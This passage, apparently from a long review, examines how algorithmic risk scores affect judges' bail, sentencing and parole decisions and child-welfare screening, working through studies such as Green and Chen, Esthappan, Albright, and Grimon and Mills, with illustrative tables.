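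The studies also classify the same decision differently. Suppose a judge sets bail, and the defendant pays it, goes home and returns to court, as he would have done without bail. This would be a correct release in the study of the mid-Atlantic city but a false positive in the Dane County study. In the city, 37 percent of the people released had been given financial conditions. A recommendation of $500 bail that nearly everyone could pay would look harmless by the city's measure and very inaccurate by the county's.

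In Kleinberg's simulation, crime also falls because the model changes who is in jail. If a court used the same model only to choose who has to post bail, the reduction would be much smaller, because bail seems to change few people's behavior.

The last difference is the judges. Dane County's commissioner heard lawyers argue each case, so he had more chance to learn facts that the PSA didn't include. He may also have been as good as the best tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city. His commitment to the PSA doesn't rule this out, because the stronger judges in that city overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones. Because Dane County had only one main decision maker, researchers can't separate the effect of his skill from that of the extra information.

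The threshold has the clearest support of the five differences, because the counts show that it changes the outcome by itself. The evidence does not show that the commissioner ranked defendants better than the PSA did, or that strict adherence to the score would help everywhere. In Virginia, strict adherence would have led to harsher treatment of young people, which many judges were trying to avoid.

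### Can people tell when a score is wrong?

Overrides should be most useful when the tool is wrong. Researchers could study this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county started giving them risk scores in 2016, but a technical fault caused the software to show some incorrect scores.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment. After the county introduced the tool, workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the same three researchers, which also found that workers were more likely to override miscalculated scores.

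In the online experiment, by contrast, participants had only a few lines about each defendant, and they moved their ratings toward altered COMPAS scores. A hotline worker has the caller's account of what happened, so she is more likely to notice when a score doesn't fit the family. She also makes these decisions for a living and may have learned what a typical score looks like.

Judges are somewhere between the two. Some errors should be easy for them to catch, because the reports in the mid-Atlantic city and the printouts in Dane County list the facts behind the score. If a clerk overlooks a pending case, the PSA's score for new arrests is 3 points too low, and a prosecutor who knows about the case can point this out without any special insight into the defendant. Judges would find it much harder to notice that the tool gives too much weight to a correctly recorded fact, or that its scores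 mean something different locally, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Even in Allegheny County, a worker who rightly distrusts a score that is too high could make the wrong decision about whether to investigate. Angelova and colleagues point out that the 2020 study could not measure how much the workers' overrides changed the accuracy of their decisions.

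## Does a score shift judges' attention and aims?

A judge has to look closely at the rest of the case to notice that a score is misleading, but having a score may make her look less closely. The score may also change how much weight she gives to risk relative to other aims, such as mercy. Either change could cancel the benefit of a better forecast.

### How a score can crowd out other facts

A judge with five minutes for a case can't study everything. If she spends some of that time on the score, or feels that because of it she already has the answer to her main question, she may skim the police affidavit or stop asking the lawyers about the defendant's life. She then makes less use of private information, which only she can weigh.

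Suppose a judge would make 40 errors in 100 cases if she only glanced at each file. Without a score, she reads closely and avoids 8 of them. With a score, she reads less closely and avoids only 3 that way, but the score helps her avoid 5 others, so she makes 32 errors in both situations.

| | Without the score | With the score | With the score and the same close reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors she avoids through private information | 8 | 3 | 8 |
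| Errors she avoids through the score | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors that remain | 32 | 32 | 27 |

The score changes ten decisions but leaves accuracy the same, because it corrects five errors and causes five new ones. The judge might have misjudged the importance of an old conviction without the score. With it, she may no longer notice that an employer has come to court to vouch for the defendant. The score therefore contains useful information, though a researcher who saw only the totals might conclude otherwise. The court could avoid the five new errors if the judge read each file before she saw the score.

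Reading less can help if a judge decides the clear cases quickly and spends the time saved on the difficult ones. This may be one reason for the better results of a trial in child protection. But skimming does harm in the cases where private information matters most.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts about how they use scores before trial. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that when he sees a high score, he looks for the reason behind it and decides whether he agrees. But he found scores most useful when he had just rushed into court and had no time to read the file. He then goes straight to the number, and without having read the file, he is less able to spot a mistake in it.

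This fits the idea of crowding but doesn't prove it. A judge in that much of a hurry might not have read the file anyway, in which case the score adds information to a decision that would otherwise have been based on very little. Researchers could test for crowding in a randomized trial by checking whether the facts in the police statement influence decisions less when the judge has a score. Utah's trial would suit this test because researchers there have already turned the police statements into data.

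### Better forecasts, different decisions

A judge who detains more people after seeing their risk scores may now think they are more dangerous. Or she may think they are as dangerous as before but be less willing to accept the danger. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an online experiment designed to separate these two changes.

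Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans without selecting for legal expertise. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the others considered applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, they randomly chose which participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk. They also randomly assigned a quarter of the participants to forecast the risk and the rest to make the decisions. They didn't ask anyone to do both, because asking people for a forecast would draw their attention to risk. They used the forecasters' average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a measure of the risk the deciders perceived.

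| | Pretrial, no algorithm | Pretrial, with algorithm | Loans, no algorithm | Loans, with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of forecasts (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained, or refused a loan | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Decisions that fit the outcome | 56.7% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 70.5% |

Forecasts improved in both settings, but the loan decisions got slightly worse. People who saw the algorithm's estimates thought applicants were much less likely to default, yet they refused about as many as people who didn't see the estimates. When participants thought the risk of default was 30 percent, they refused 19 percent of applicants if they had seen the estimates and 9 percent if they hadn't.

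In the pretrial setting, participants who saw the estimates reacted more strongly to differences in risk. Each additional 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the algorithm and by 2.39 with it. In Green and Chen's fitted curves, the chance of detention with the algorithm fell from about 28 to 22 percent for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent, and rose from about 70 to 79 percent for one with a perceived risk of 60 percent.

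Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had changed only people's forecasts. In the loans setting, refusals would have fallen from 22 to 15 percent, and the share of decisions that fit the outcome would have risen from 71 to 76 percent. The participants' greater caution cancelled both gains. In the pretrial setting, better forecasts alone would have changed little, and the stronger reaction to risk raised accuracy from 58 to 60 percent. It also lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap. So paying more attention to risk can make decisions more accurate while moving them away from another goal, in this case equal treatment.

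These results depend on the assumption that deciders perceived the same risk as forecasters, which may be wrong. Forecasters chose a number on the same scale as the algorithm's estimate and earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had good reason to take the estimate seriously. Deciders had no such bonus. If they mostly ignored the estimates, that would explain why loan refusals stayed the same, even if no one became more cautious.

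The pretrial result has a different weakness, which is that decisions could seem to follow risk more closely even if nobody gave it more weight. This would happen if the algorithm made participants agree more about each defendant's risk, because the forecasters' average would then be closer to each decider's own estimate. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the algorithm made people more confident in their estimates.

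Double counting is one possible reason the PSA made Dane County's commissioner stricter with high scorers and more lenient with low scorers. Another is that the PSA led the commissioner to give more weight to risk.

### Rich and poor defendants

Some facts about a defendant, such as poverty, can count for or against him, depending on what the judge is thinking about. A judge may be more lenient with a poor thief when she considers how much punishment he deserves, but stricter when she considers how likely he is to steal again. A score could therefore change a poor defendant's sentence by drawing the judge's attention to his risk of reoffending.

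In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) tested this by asking 340 American judges to choose a sentence in a fictional case. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and judges saw the case with or without a risk assessment. With the assessment, judges became less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one.

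A court that looked only at its overall incarceration rate could miss the two changes, because they partly or wholly cancel out. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If each judge sentenced one defendant and the four groups were the same size, each group had about 85 judges, and a difference between two groups would have to be about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

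The experiment also doesn't show why the sentences changed because, as Green and Chen point out, it recorded the judges' decisions but not their estimates of risk. The judges may have given risk more weight, or they may have read the same assessment as more alarming when the defendant was poor. Because the defendants were fictional, nobody can say which sentences would have prevented a crime.

### What else judges want from a decision

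Besides reducing risk, judges consider what a person deserves for what he did, and they sometimes want to show mercy. They also have to get through the day's cases and would rather not be blamed for a disaster. Esthappan's interviews with 27 judges, held between July 2022 and July 2023, show how judges use scores to reconcile these aims. Those interviewed made up 44 percent of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts studied. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

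Many of the judges decided whether to trust a score by comparing it with their own view of the charge. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old with a high score who was caught with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. She rejected the recommended strict supervision or electronic monitoring because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a defendant with a low score because he had used a high-capacity ammunition magazine, which the score didn't account for. Another judge advised following the score when a judge already planned to release the person. Judges who did this would often agree with the tool, but it would have little influence on their decisions.

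Public blame worked in a similar way. Judges told Esthappan they feared releasing someone who then hurt a person, because it would be in the news. They said nobody would hold them to account for jailing someone needlessly. Judge Hall admitted he sometimes cites the score to justify a release that the victim opposes. When judges went against a score in court, they habitually began with "despite" and then gave their own assessment.

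Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively, mainly to legitimize punitive decisions. Judges described this selective use themselves, and Esthappan saw some of it in court, so the evidence for it is good. The evidence that selective use makes courts harsher is much weaker, because Judge Hall's release and Judge Garcia's crack cocaine case were both lenient, and Esthappan acknowledges that the study doesn't systematically measure effects on release. When judges cite a score to defend a decision they had already made, the score may not have changed that decision.

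### When a recommendation lowers the cost of a mistake

Kentucky provides better evidence that blame affects decisions. Judges there could already hear a defendant's risk level before the 2011 law recommended release without cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright argues that if judges use algorithms only for information, the recommendation should have changed nothing, because it followed directly from a risk level they already knew.

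Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group. Release without cash bail rose by about 50 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase may have come from the law's other change, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 percent of cases and adjusted for the rest, which gave the increase of 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

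A second test covered people charged with misdemeanors who had no missed court dates, no pending cases and no other risk factors. Judges should be able to see that these people are low-risk without a tool, but release without cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges, because if a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to the legislature that wrote it. Suppose a judge expects half the people from whom she demands cash to stay in jail, and she assigns a harm of 1 to each person who does. Demanding cash then has an expected harm of 0.5. If she releases someone who then misses court or is arrested, she is criticized, which she counts as a harm of 5. Releasing a defendant with a 15 percent risk has an expected harm of 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, so she demands cash. If the recommendation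 halves the criticism, the expected harm of release falls to about 0.38, and she releases him even though she still thinks his risk is 15 percent.

Nobody measured how much criticism Kentucky's judges expected, so expecting less blame is only one explanation that fits. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature wanted them to. Judges heard only a label such as "moderate," so others may have inferred from the legislature's willingness to release moderate-risk defendants that the label meant less danger than they had assumed. That inference is less plausible for defendants with no risk factors, whose release rate also rose.

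In an earlier presentation of the study, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

### When a recommendation raises the cost of a mistake

A recommendation can also expose a judge to more blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant with low bail committed a lethal crime. One of the critics' complaints was that the bail didn't fit the defendant's risk assessment.

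McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this pressure. In the model, a mistake feels worse to the judge if she made it against advice. The extra cost could come from public criticism or an audit, or from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose that a needless demand for cash costs her a, and releasing someone who then misses court or is arrested costs her b. If the tool recommended cash, a bad release costs an additional d. She should demand cash when the risk is above:

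a / (a + b + d)

If a is 1 and b is 3, the judge's threshold without advice is 1/4, or 25 percent. If going against a recommendation for cash bail raises the weight she gives a bad release from 3 to 5, her threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17 percent. A defendant with a 20 percent risk would now have to pay, although her estimate of his risk is the same.

This can make a recommendation worse than none. Suppose the tool recommends cash for 100 defendants, and the recommendation adds nothing to what the judge already knows. She can tell from her private information that 60 of them have a 20 percent risk and 40 have a 50 percent risk. The table uses the original costs of 1 and 3 and leaves out the extra blame, because only the judge bears it.

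| | 60 defendants at 20% risk | 40 defendants at 50% risk | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | Released: 60 × 0.2 × 3 = 36 | Cash: 40 × 0.5 × 1 = 20 | 56 |
| Recommendation for cash | Cash: 60 × 0.8 × 1 = 48 | Cash: 40 × 0.5 × 1 = 20 | 68 |

The judge knew which defendants to release, but the recommendation made it too risky for her to act on what she knew. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this pressure matters most when the right decision is uncertain, since a judge who is sure she is right doesn't fear making a mistake. They suggest that a designer could have the tool issue less often the recommendation that people follow too readily, or let it give no advice when it can't distinguish the options well.

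The model is theoretical, so it can't show how large the extra cost is in any real court. It also assumes that a judge without advice weighs the two kinds of mistake as society would. The judges in Esthappan's study expected blame for bad releases and none for needless detention, which suggests that they don't. If that makes them too strict already, a lenient recommendation that protects them from blame could bring their decisions closer to what the public would want, even without giving them new information. A recommendation for cash bail would move their decisions further away.

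### Mistake or different aim?

When a judge departs from a score, she may have misjudged the risk, or she may be pursuing a different goal. We can't tell which from accuracy alone. Suppose a court's rule is to demand cash when the risk is above 40 percent, and two judges each release 100 young defendants whose true risk is 45 percent. The first judge wrongly believes the risk is 30 percent. The second knows it is 45 percent, but demands cash from young people only above 50 percent because she thinks they deserve another chance. About 45 of each judge's 100 defendants will miss court or be arrested again, so the judges' accuracy is identical. Better forecasts would change the first judge's decisions but not the second's.

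Changing how much a false positive counts compared with a false negative doesn't solve this problem if the same weights apply to everyone. The second judge uses one threshold for young people and another for older people. A researcher who calls her releases errors has to assume that she should have used the same threshold for both, which is a claim about justice that rearrest data can't support.

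A different aim isn't necessarily a good one. Sentencing judges may consider desert, but the law in Angelova's mid-Atlantic city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge there who detains someone because he seems to deserve it is breaking the rules, even if her forecasts are good. Few people would defend detaining someone to spare a judge bad press. Judges also sometimes depart from a score without making a mistake or pursuing a considered aim. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of resistance to a risk tool among Pennsylvania judges, points to organizational reasons why judges may not use a score.

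Defenders of algorithms can reply that a stated aim may only be an excuse. A judge can explain almost any bad forecast afterwards as mercy or concern for public safety, and may sincerely believe the explanation. People can't reliably report their own reasoning. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who saw the algorithm's estimates seemed to base their decisions more on risk, but afterwards they expressed less support for doing so than participants who hadn't seen the estimates. Esthappan's interviews have the same limitation, since a judge who says that a score left out something important may just have disliked the result.

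Researchers could test whether mercy is an excuse for misjudging risk by asking judges for forecasts and decisions separately. Ideally, they would use old cases with known outcomes so that they could reward accurate forecasts. If a judge correctly forecasts that young defendants are risky but still releases them, she has a different aim. If she underestimates their risk, she has made a mistake, even if she says she was being merciful. The forecasts and decisions would have to come from different judges, or from the same judges on separate occasions, so that the forecasts don't influence the decisions.

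Another test is to show a judge what happened to the people she released. If she had misjudged the risk, expecting 30 percent of them to get into trouble when 45 percent did, she should change her decisions. She should carry on as before if she already knew the risk and released them out of mercy. The test works only for released defendants.

A judge who genuinely holds an aim should also apply it similarly to similar cases. Leniency toward young defendants in Virginia passes this test fairly well, because it was widespread and remained after researchers accounted for a more detailed forecast. The drop in release rates in the mid-Atlantic city after an unrelated defendant's violent crime fails the test, because nothing about the later defendants had changed and the effect wore off within a few shifts. Fear of blame could explain that drop, whereas no principle of desert or mercy would make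 a defendant's treatment depend on what a stranger did that week.

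## When does adding an algorithm improve human decisions?

Advice from an algorithm can improve a person's decisions and still leave them worse than the algorithm's own. Suppose a judge alone gets 60 of 100 cases right, an algorithm alone gets 80, and the judge with the algorithm's advice gets 72. The advice adds 12 correct decisions, but the court would get another 8 right if it let the algorithm decide. Now suppose the judge alone gets 80 right, the algorithm alone gets 60, and the judge with the algorithm's advice gets 83. The advice adds only 3 correct decisions, but the judge with advice does better than either the judge or the algorithm alone.

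Researchers call it "augmentation" when a person with an algorithm makes better decisions than the person alone, and "synergy" when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the algorithm alone. A court that can't legally leave bail decisions to a machine mainly needs augmentation. Synergy matters when the court decides how much discretion judges should have, because if the algorithm alone would do better than the pair, that discretion makes decisions less accurate.

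### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of which tested older predictive systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and almost none of its studies appeared in the earlier analysis. The table gives the average difference in performance divided by the typical spread, with 95 percent intervals. A positive number means that people working with AI did better.

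| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the people and the AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If performance follows a bell curve, an effect size of 0.53 means that a random person with AI does better than a random person without it about 65 percent of the time. AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Green and Chen's participants fit this pattern. They predicted better with the algorithm's estimate than without it, but would have done best by copying it.

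The result depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. The two findings are consistent, because a strong AI can correct more of a person's mistakes, but a person who sometimes overrules it also loses more by doing so.

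The type of task matters for the same reason. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decision tasks and significantly better results in creation tasks. In the newer studies, AI alone clearly beat people at decisions, while the two performed similarly at creating things. A bail ruling is a decision, so it belongs to the less promising group.

In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its answer. They call these comparisons exploratory because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

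Results varied greatly between experiments, so both averages are a poor guide to any one use. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone. Researchers pick the better of the human alone and the AI alone as the benchmark after seeing the results, so luck makes it slightly too high. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. That analysis also left out simple predictive models, so a trial of the PSA would not have qualified.

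The averages also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, which aren't equally valuable in court. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence from an experiment with law students that AI can make legal work more efficient. A judge who reaches the same bail decisions faster saves time, but the defendants may not benefit. Field studies are needed to find out whether the people affected by decisions are better off.

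### A trial in child protection

The most encouraging field trial took place in a large Colorado county, where social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave the workers risk scores for some families, chosen at random. The figures here come from the February 2026 version of their paper.

Teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning. They read out the allegation, look up the family's history, and discuss the case until they all agree. They send an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022, and it covered 4,681 children. They randomized households, so a family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

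The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. It draws mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and doesn't use the new allegation. Its AUC of 0.76 is higher than those of the pretrial tools. Managers encouraged the workers to look at the score but did not require it, and the teams' notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 percent of cases.

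Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit that can point to abuse or neglect. The intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

| Hospital visits | Per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54 | −13% | −28% to +3% |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | −43% to +2% |
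| Avoidable emergency room visit | 14 | −12% | −36% to +13% |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 8 | −44% | −88% to +2% |
| Deliberate injury | 1.5 | −34% | −82% to +12% |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | −71% to +40% |

All six outcomes fell, though chance could explain any one of the declines. An index that weights the six equally fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval running from a fall of 0.10 to a fall just above zero in size. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. Several other methods gave similar results, although one result was only borderline. They detected no change in new reports to the hotline or in foster care placements, but the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about placements.

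The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. In January 2025, Grimon and Mills reported a 29 percent fall in child injuries. The newer version leaves out 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that never consulted the tool. It also corrects a software error that had made the reduction in disparities between groups of children look highly statistically significant. After the correction, that reduction could be due to chance.

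### Better choices without following the score

With the tool, the workers did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. A child's score had almost no relation to the chance of an investigation, with or without the tool. A court administrator who tracked how often decisions agreed with scores would have concluded that the scores had no influence.

But teams that saw the score chose different children to investigate. Among the children not investigated, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score. Among those investigated, the share in whom investigators found an injury was 11 percent when the team had seen the score and 6 percent when it hadn't. The investigators normally didn't know the scores, so they probably weren't just looking harder.

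Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of it. If so, the score helped workers consider other facts rather than crowding them out. The teams' notes give this explanation some support. With the score, teams mentioned siblings and custody about 4 percentage points more often, and used words such as "new," "prior" and "immediate" also about 4 points more often. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear."

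The workers may also have looked for children an investigation would help, and those aren't always the children at highest risk. In the past year, the county had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the top score, and another visit to them might have added little.

The size of the effect is a little hard to believe. The teams did not investigate about 70 percent of children, so if those children were safer by 0.06 standard deviations, the other 30 percent must have been in more danger by about 0.14. Yet harm among the investigated children was also slightly lower than in the control group, so the teams' investigations must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child than the control group's did. That is over a third of the gap in harm between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't. Investigations could be that effective,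 but it is more likely that chance made the estimate somewhat too large.

Seeing any score, whatever the number, might also have helped by reminding workers to think about the family's history. But a temporary fault hid the score from workers for 11 percent of the children assigned to it, and those children did no better than the control group. Working in teams may have mattered too. Several people heard each allegation before anyone opened the tool, and one person's odd reaction could not settle the case. Both groups worked this way, so teamwork can't explain the difference between them, but a judge who decides alone in five minutes might not get the same benefit from a score.

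### Did the teams beat the algorithm too?

Comparing the two arms of the trial shows augmentation. To look for synergy, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favor, that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been just as safe without a visit. They then tried many values for how much a visit helps the children whom only the algorithm would have picked.

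The teams with the score did better than this favorable version of the algorithm at realistic values, but the difference could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. Their evidence that the combination outperformed people alone is stronger, because it comes from random assignment.

Requiring workers to investigate every child with the highest risk score, 20, might have helped before they had the tool, but would have had much less to correct afterwards. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and were not investigated later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With it, the figure was only 0.1.

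An algorithm-only rule would also have investigated Hispanic and low-income children more often than the workers did. But giving workers the score seems to have led them to investigate fewer low-scoring Black children. The control group investigated these children at much higher rates than other low-scoring children. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

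### A second trial, with a different route

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors got the risk score and used it to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

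Here decisions did move toward the score, and reports fell. But reports are a less convincing outcome than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the adults whom a neighbor or teacher might have reported, so the placements themselves could explain some of the fall, much as jail prevents new arrests while a person is held. That may still be a benefit, but it has to outweigh the harm to the child of leaving home. Grimon and Mills, who found no clear change in new reports, argue that such reports are a noisy measure of how children are doing.

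The two trials are good evidence that risk scores can help professionals, and they suggest why courts have found it harder to benefit. An investigation can uncover an injury and bring services to a family, while setting bail at $500 seems to change the behavior of few defendants. A score based on history also complements a worker who has just heard a new allegation. Averaging works best when errors differ, and a team's mistakes about a phone call should have little to do with a formula's mistakes about old records. The workers could already look up almost everything in the score, as judges often can, so they probably gained time and a better sense of how much weight to give each fact.

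### Pennsylvania's parole board

The best-known favorable result from criminal justice comes from Pennsylvania, where the parole board began receiving machine-learning forecasts in the second half of 2012. Each prisoner was forecast to be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for another crime, or not arrested (Berk 2016, *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*). The board also saw whether the forecast's reliability was low, medium or high.

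Berk studied prisoners who had just served their minimum sentence and were up for parole for the first time. The board released 62 percent of them when no forecast was ready in time, and 58 percent when it had one. He then compared 10,381 people paroled before and after the board began receiving forecasts. The odds of a violent arrest under supervision, relative to no arrest, fell by 34 percent, and the odds of a nonviolent arrest fell by 19 percent. That means the share arrested for violence fell from about 3.3 to 2.3 percent, and the share arrested for other crimes fell from about 31 to 27 percent.

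These are large improvements, and it isn't clear that the board's decisions changed enough to produce them. Out of every 100 hearings, the earlier board released 62 people, and about 21 of them were arrested. The later board released 58, and about 17 were arrested. Refusing four more people could explain the drop in arrests only if nearly all four would have been arrested. Otherwise the board must also have swapped many risky parolees for safer ones.

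Berk looked for such swaps by building a model of the board's decisions when it had forecasts, then applying it to prisoners whose forecasts came too late. The model's prediction differed from the board's actual decision for 17 percent of the prisoners the board had released and 48 percent of those it had refused, or about 29 percent of all decisions. But models of this kind got about 30 percent of the board's decisions wrong anyway, so the differences could just be the model's errors. Berk warns against taking the figures literally.

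There is stronger evidence that forecasts influenced the board's decisions about prisoners without a violent current offense. Among those with a highly reliable forecast of violence, the board released 54 percent when it didn't know the forecast and 39 percent when it did. This difference is consistent with the fall in violent arrests but doesn't explain the fall in nonviolent arrests, since release rates for prisoners with a highly reliable forecast of nonviolent crime hardly changed.

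Because the study compares earlier hearings with later ones, anything else that changed around the end of 2012 could have contributed, such as how police made arrests or how officers supervised parolees. The board's membership also changed from time to time. Berk points out that much effort went into explaining the forecasts to board members, who may have started reading the usual files more carefully. His estimates also assume that arrests followed a straight-line trend over time. With more flexible trends, the estimates stayed about the same size but were too imprecise to rule out chance.

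If the forecasts did help, a plausible reason is that refusing parole keeps someone in prison for months or years, so changing even a few parole decisions can prevent more arrests than changing bail amounts.

### Mecklenburg County

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, uses the same tool as Dane County but seems to have had much more success. Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, studied 93,950 cases there for the research organization MDRC. After the county started using the PSA in June 2014, judges relied less on cash bail and more defendants went home before trial, with no sign of an increase in missed court dates or new charges. Guilty pleas and convictions also fell, perhaps because fewer people were pleading guilty to get out of jail.

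The PSA can explain little of this. In Mecklenburg, a magistrate sets the first release conditions just after the arrest, and staff prepare the PSA report later, for the defendant's first court appearance. Redcross and colleagues found that most of the change in conditions happened at the magistrate's stage, so it can't have been a response to the PSA scores.

The county had also trained its magistrates and judges in pretrial release, and its leadership changed soon afterwards. Those are more likely causes. The study also doesn't compare using a score with using none, because the county had been using a different tool, from Virginia, since 2011.

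The method limits what anyone can conclude about misconduct. Redcross and colleagues used monthly figures from January 2012 to May 2014 to predict what would have happened without the reforms, then compared that prediction with what happened. They chose not to report statistical significance because the figures varied so much from month to month, and they call their findings suggestive. With that much variation, a small rise in missed court dates could have gone unnoticed.

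Even so, people spent less time in jail, which is a benefit. The county seems to have achieved this by persuading officials to release more people, which does not require better forecasts. Utah's PSA had a similar effect on judges who had been requiring cash bail from nearly everyone. When a court is much stricter than it needs to be, a tool can help by making release feel normal, but so can training or a new rule.

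### Do warnings help?

If a risk score is useful in some cases and misleading in others, changing how judges use it might make it more helpful to courts. The remedy courts have ordered is a written warning. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that sentencing judges could use algorithmic risk assessments only if the assessments came with written warnings about their limits.

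In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested such warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. Participants considered 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and how confident participants felt. But the warnings did not change their decisions to grant bail, and participants got no better at identifying who reoffended. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made almost no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

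The warnings therefore changed people's risk estimates without changing their decisions, probably because most of the changed estimates stayed on the same side of the highest risk a participant would accept. In the smaller experiment with COMPAS scores, a warning also did not significantly affect accuracy. Judges might respond differently from former jurors, though a judge who sees the same warning in every file may be more likely to stop reading it.

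A general warning applies equally to good and bad scores, so a judge who takes it seriously will trust every score a little less. To correct the right mistakes, she needs to know which scores are likely to be wrong. She could act on a note that the tool missed a pending charge, or that it is poor at ranking Native American defendants by their risk of missing court.

### Judging first, feedback and reasons

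A judge could write down her own view before she sees the score. This should help her keep reading the file closely, which she might not do if she saw the score first, and it would keep the score from influencing how she reads it. It may also make her reluctant to change her mind, which is harmful if the score predicts better than she does. Everyone in Grgić-Hlača's bail experiment made a prediction before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether this order helped or hurt. The Colorado teams heard the allegation before they saw the score, and harm fell, but Grimon and Mills did not vary the order either.

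When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants the outcome after every case, participants didn't follow the algorithm's advice more, though the groups were small. In court, feedback on past overrides could also mislead a judge about which of her hunches to trust, because it can cover only people she released. Suppose she overrides 100 recommendations, 70 times to demand cash and 30 times to release. If 10 of the 30 miss court, her report will list ten mistakes, all of them lenient. It can't include any defendants from whom she demanded cash needlessly. She could reasonably conclude that she should be stricter, even if most of her errors were needless demands for cash. A fairer report would compare her with other judges who had similar defendants and released more of them.

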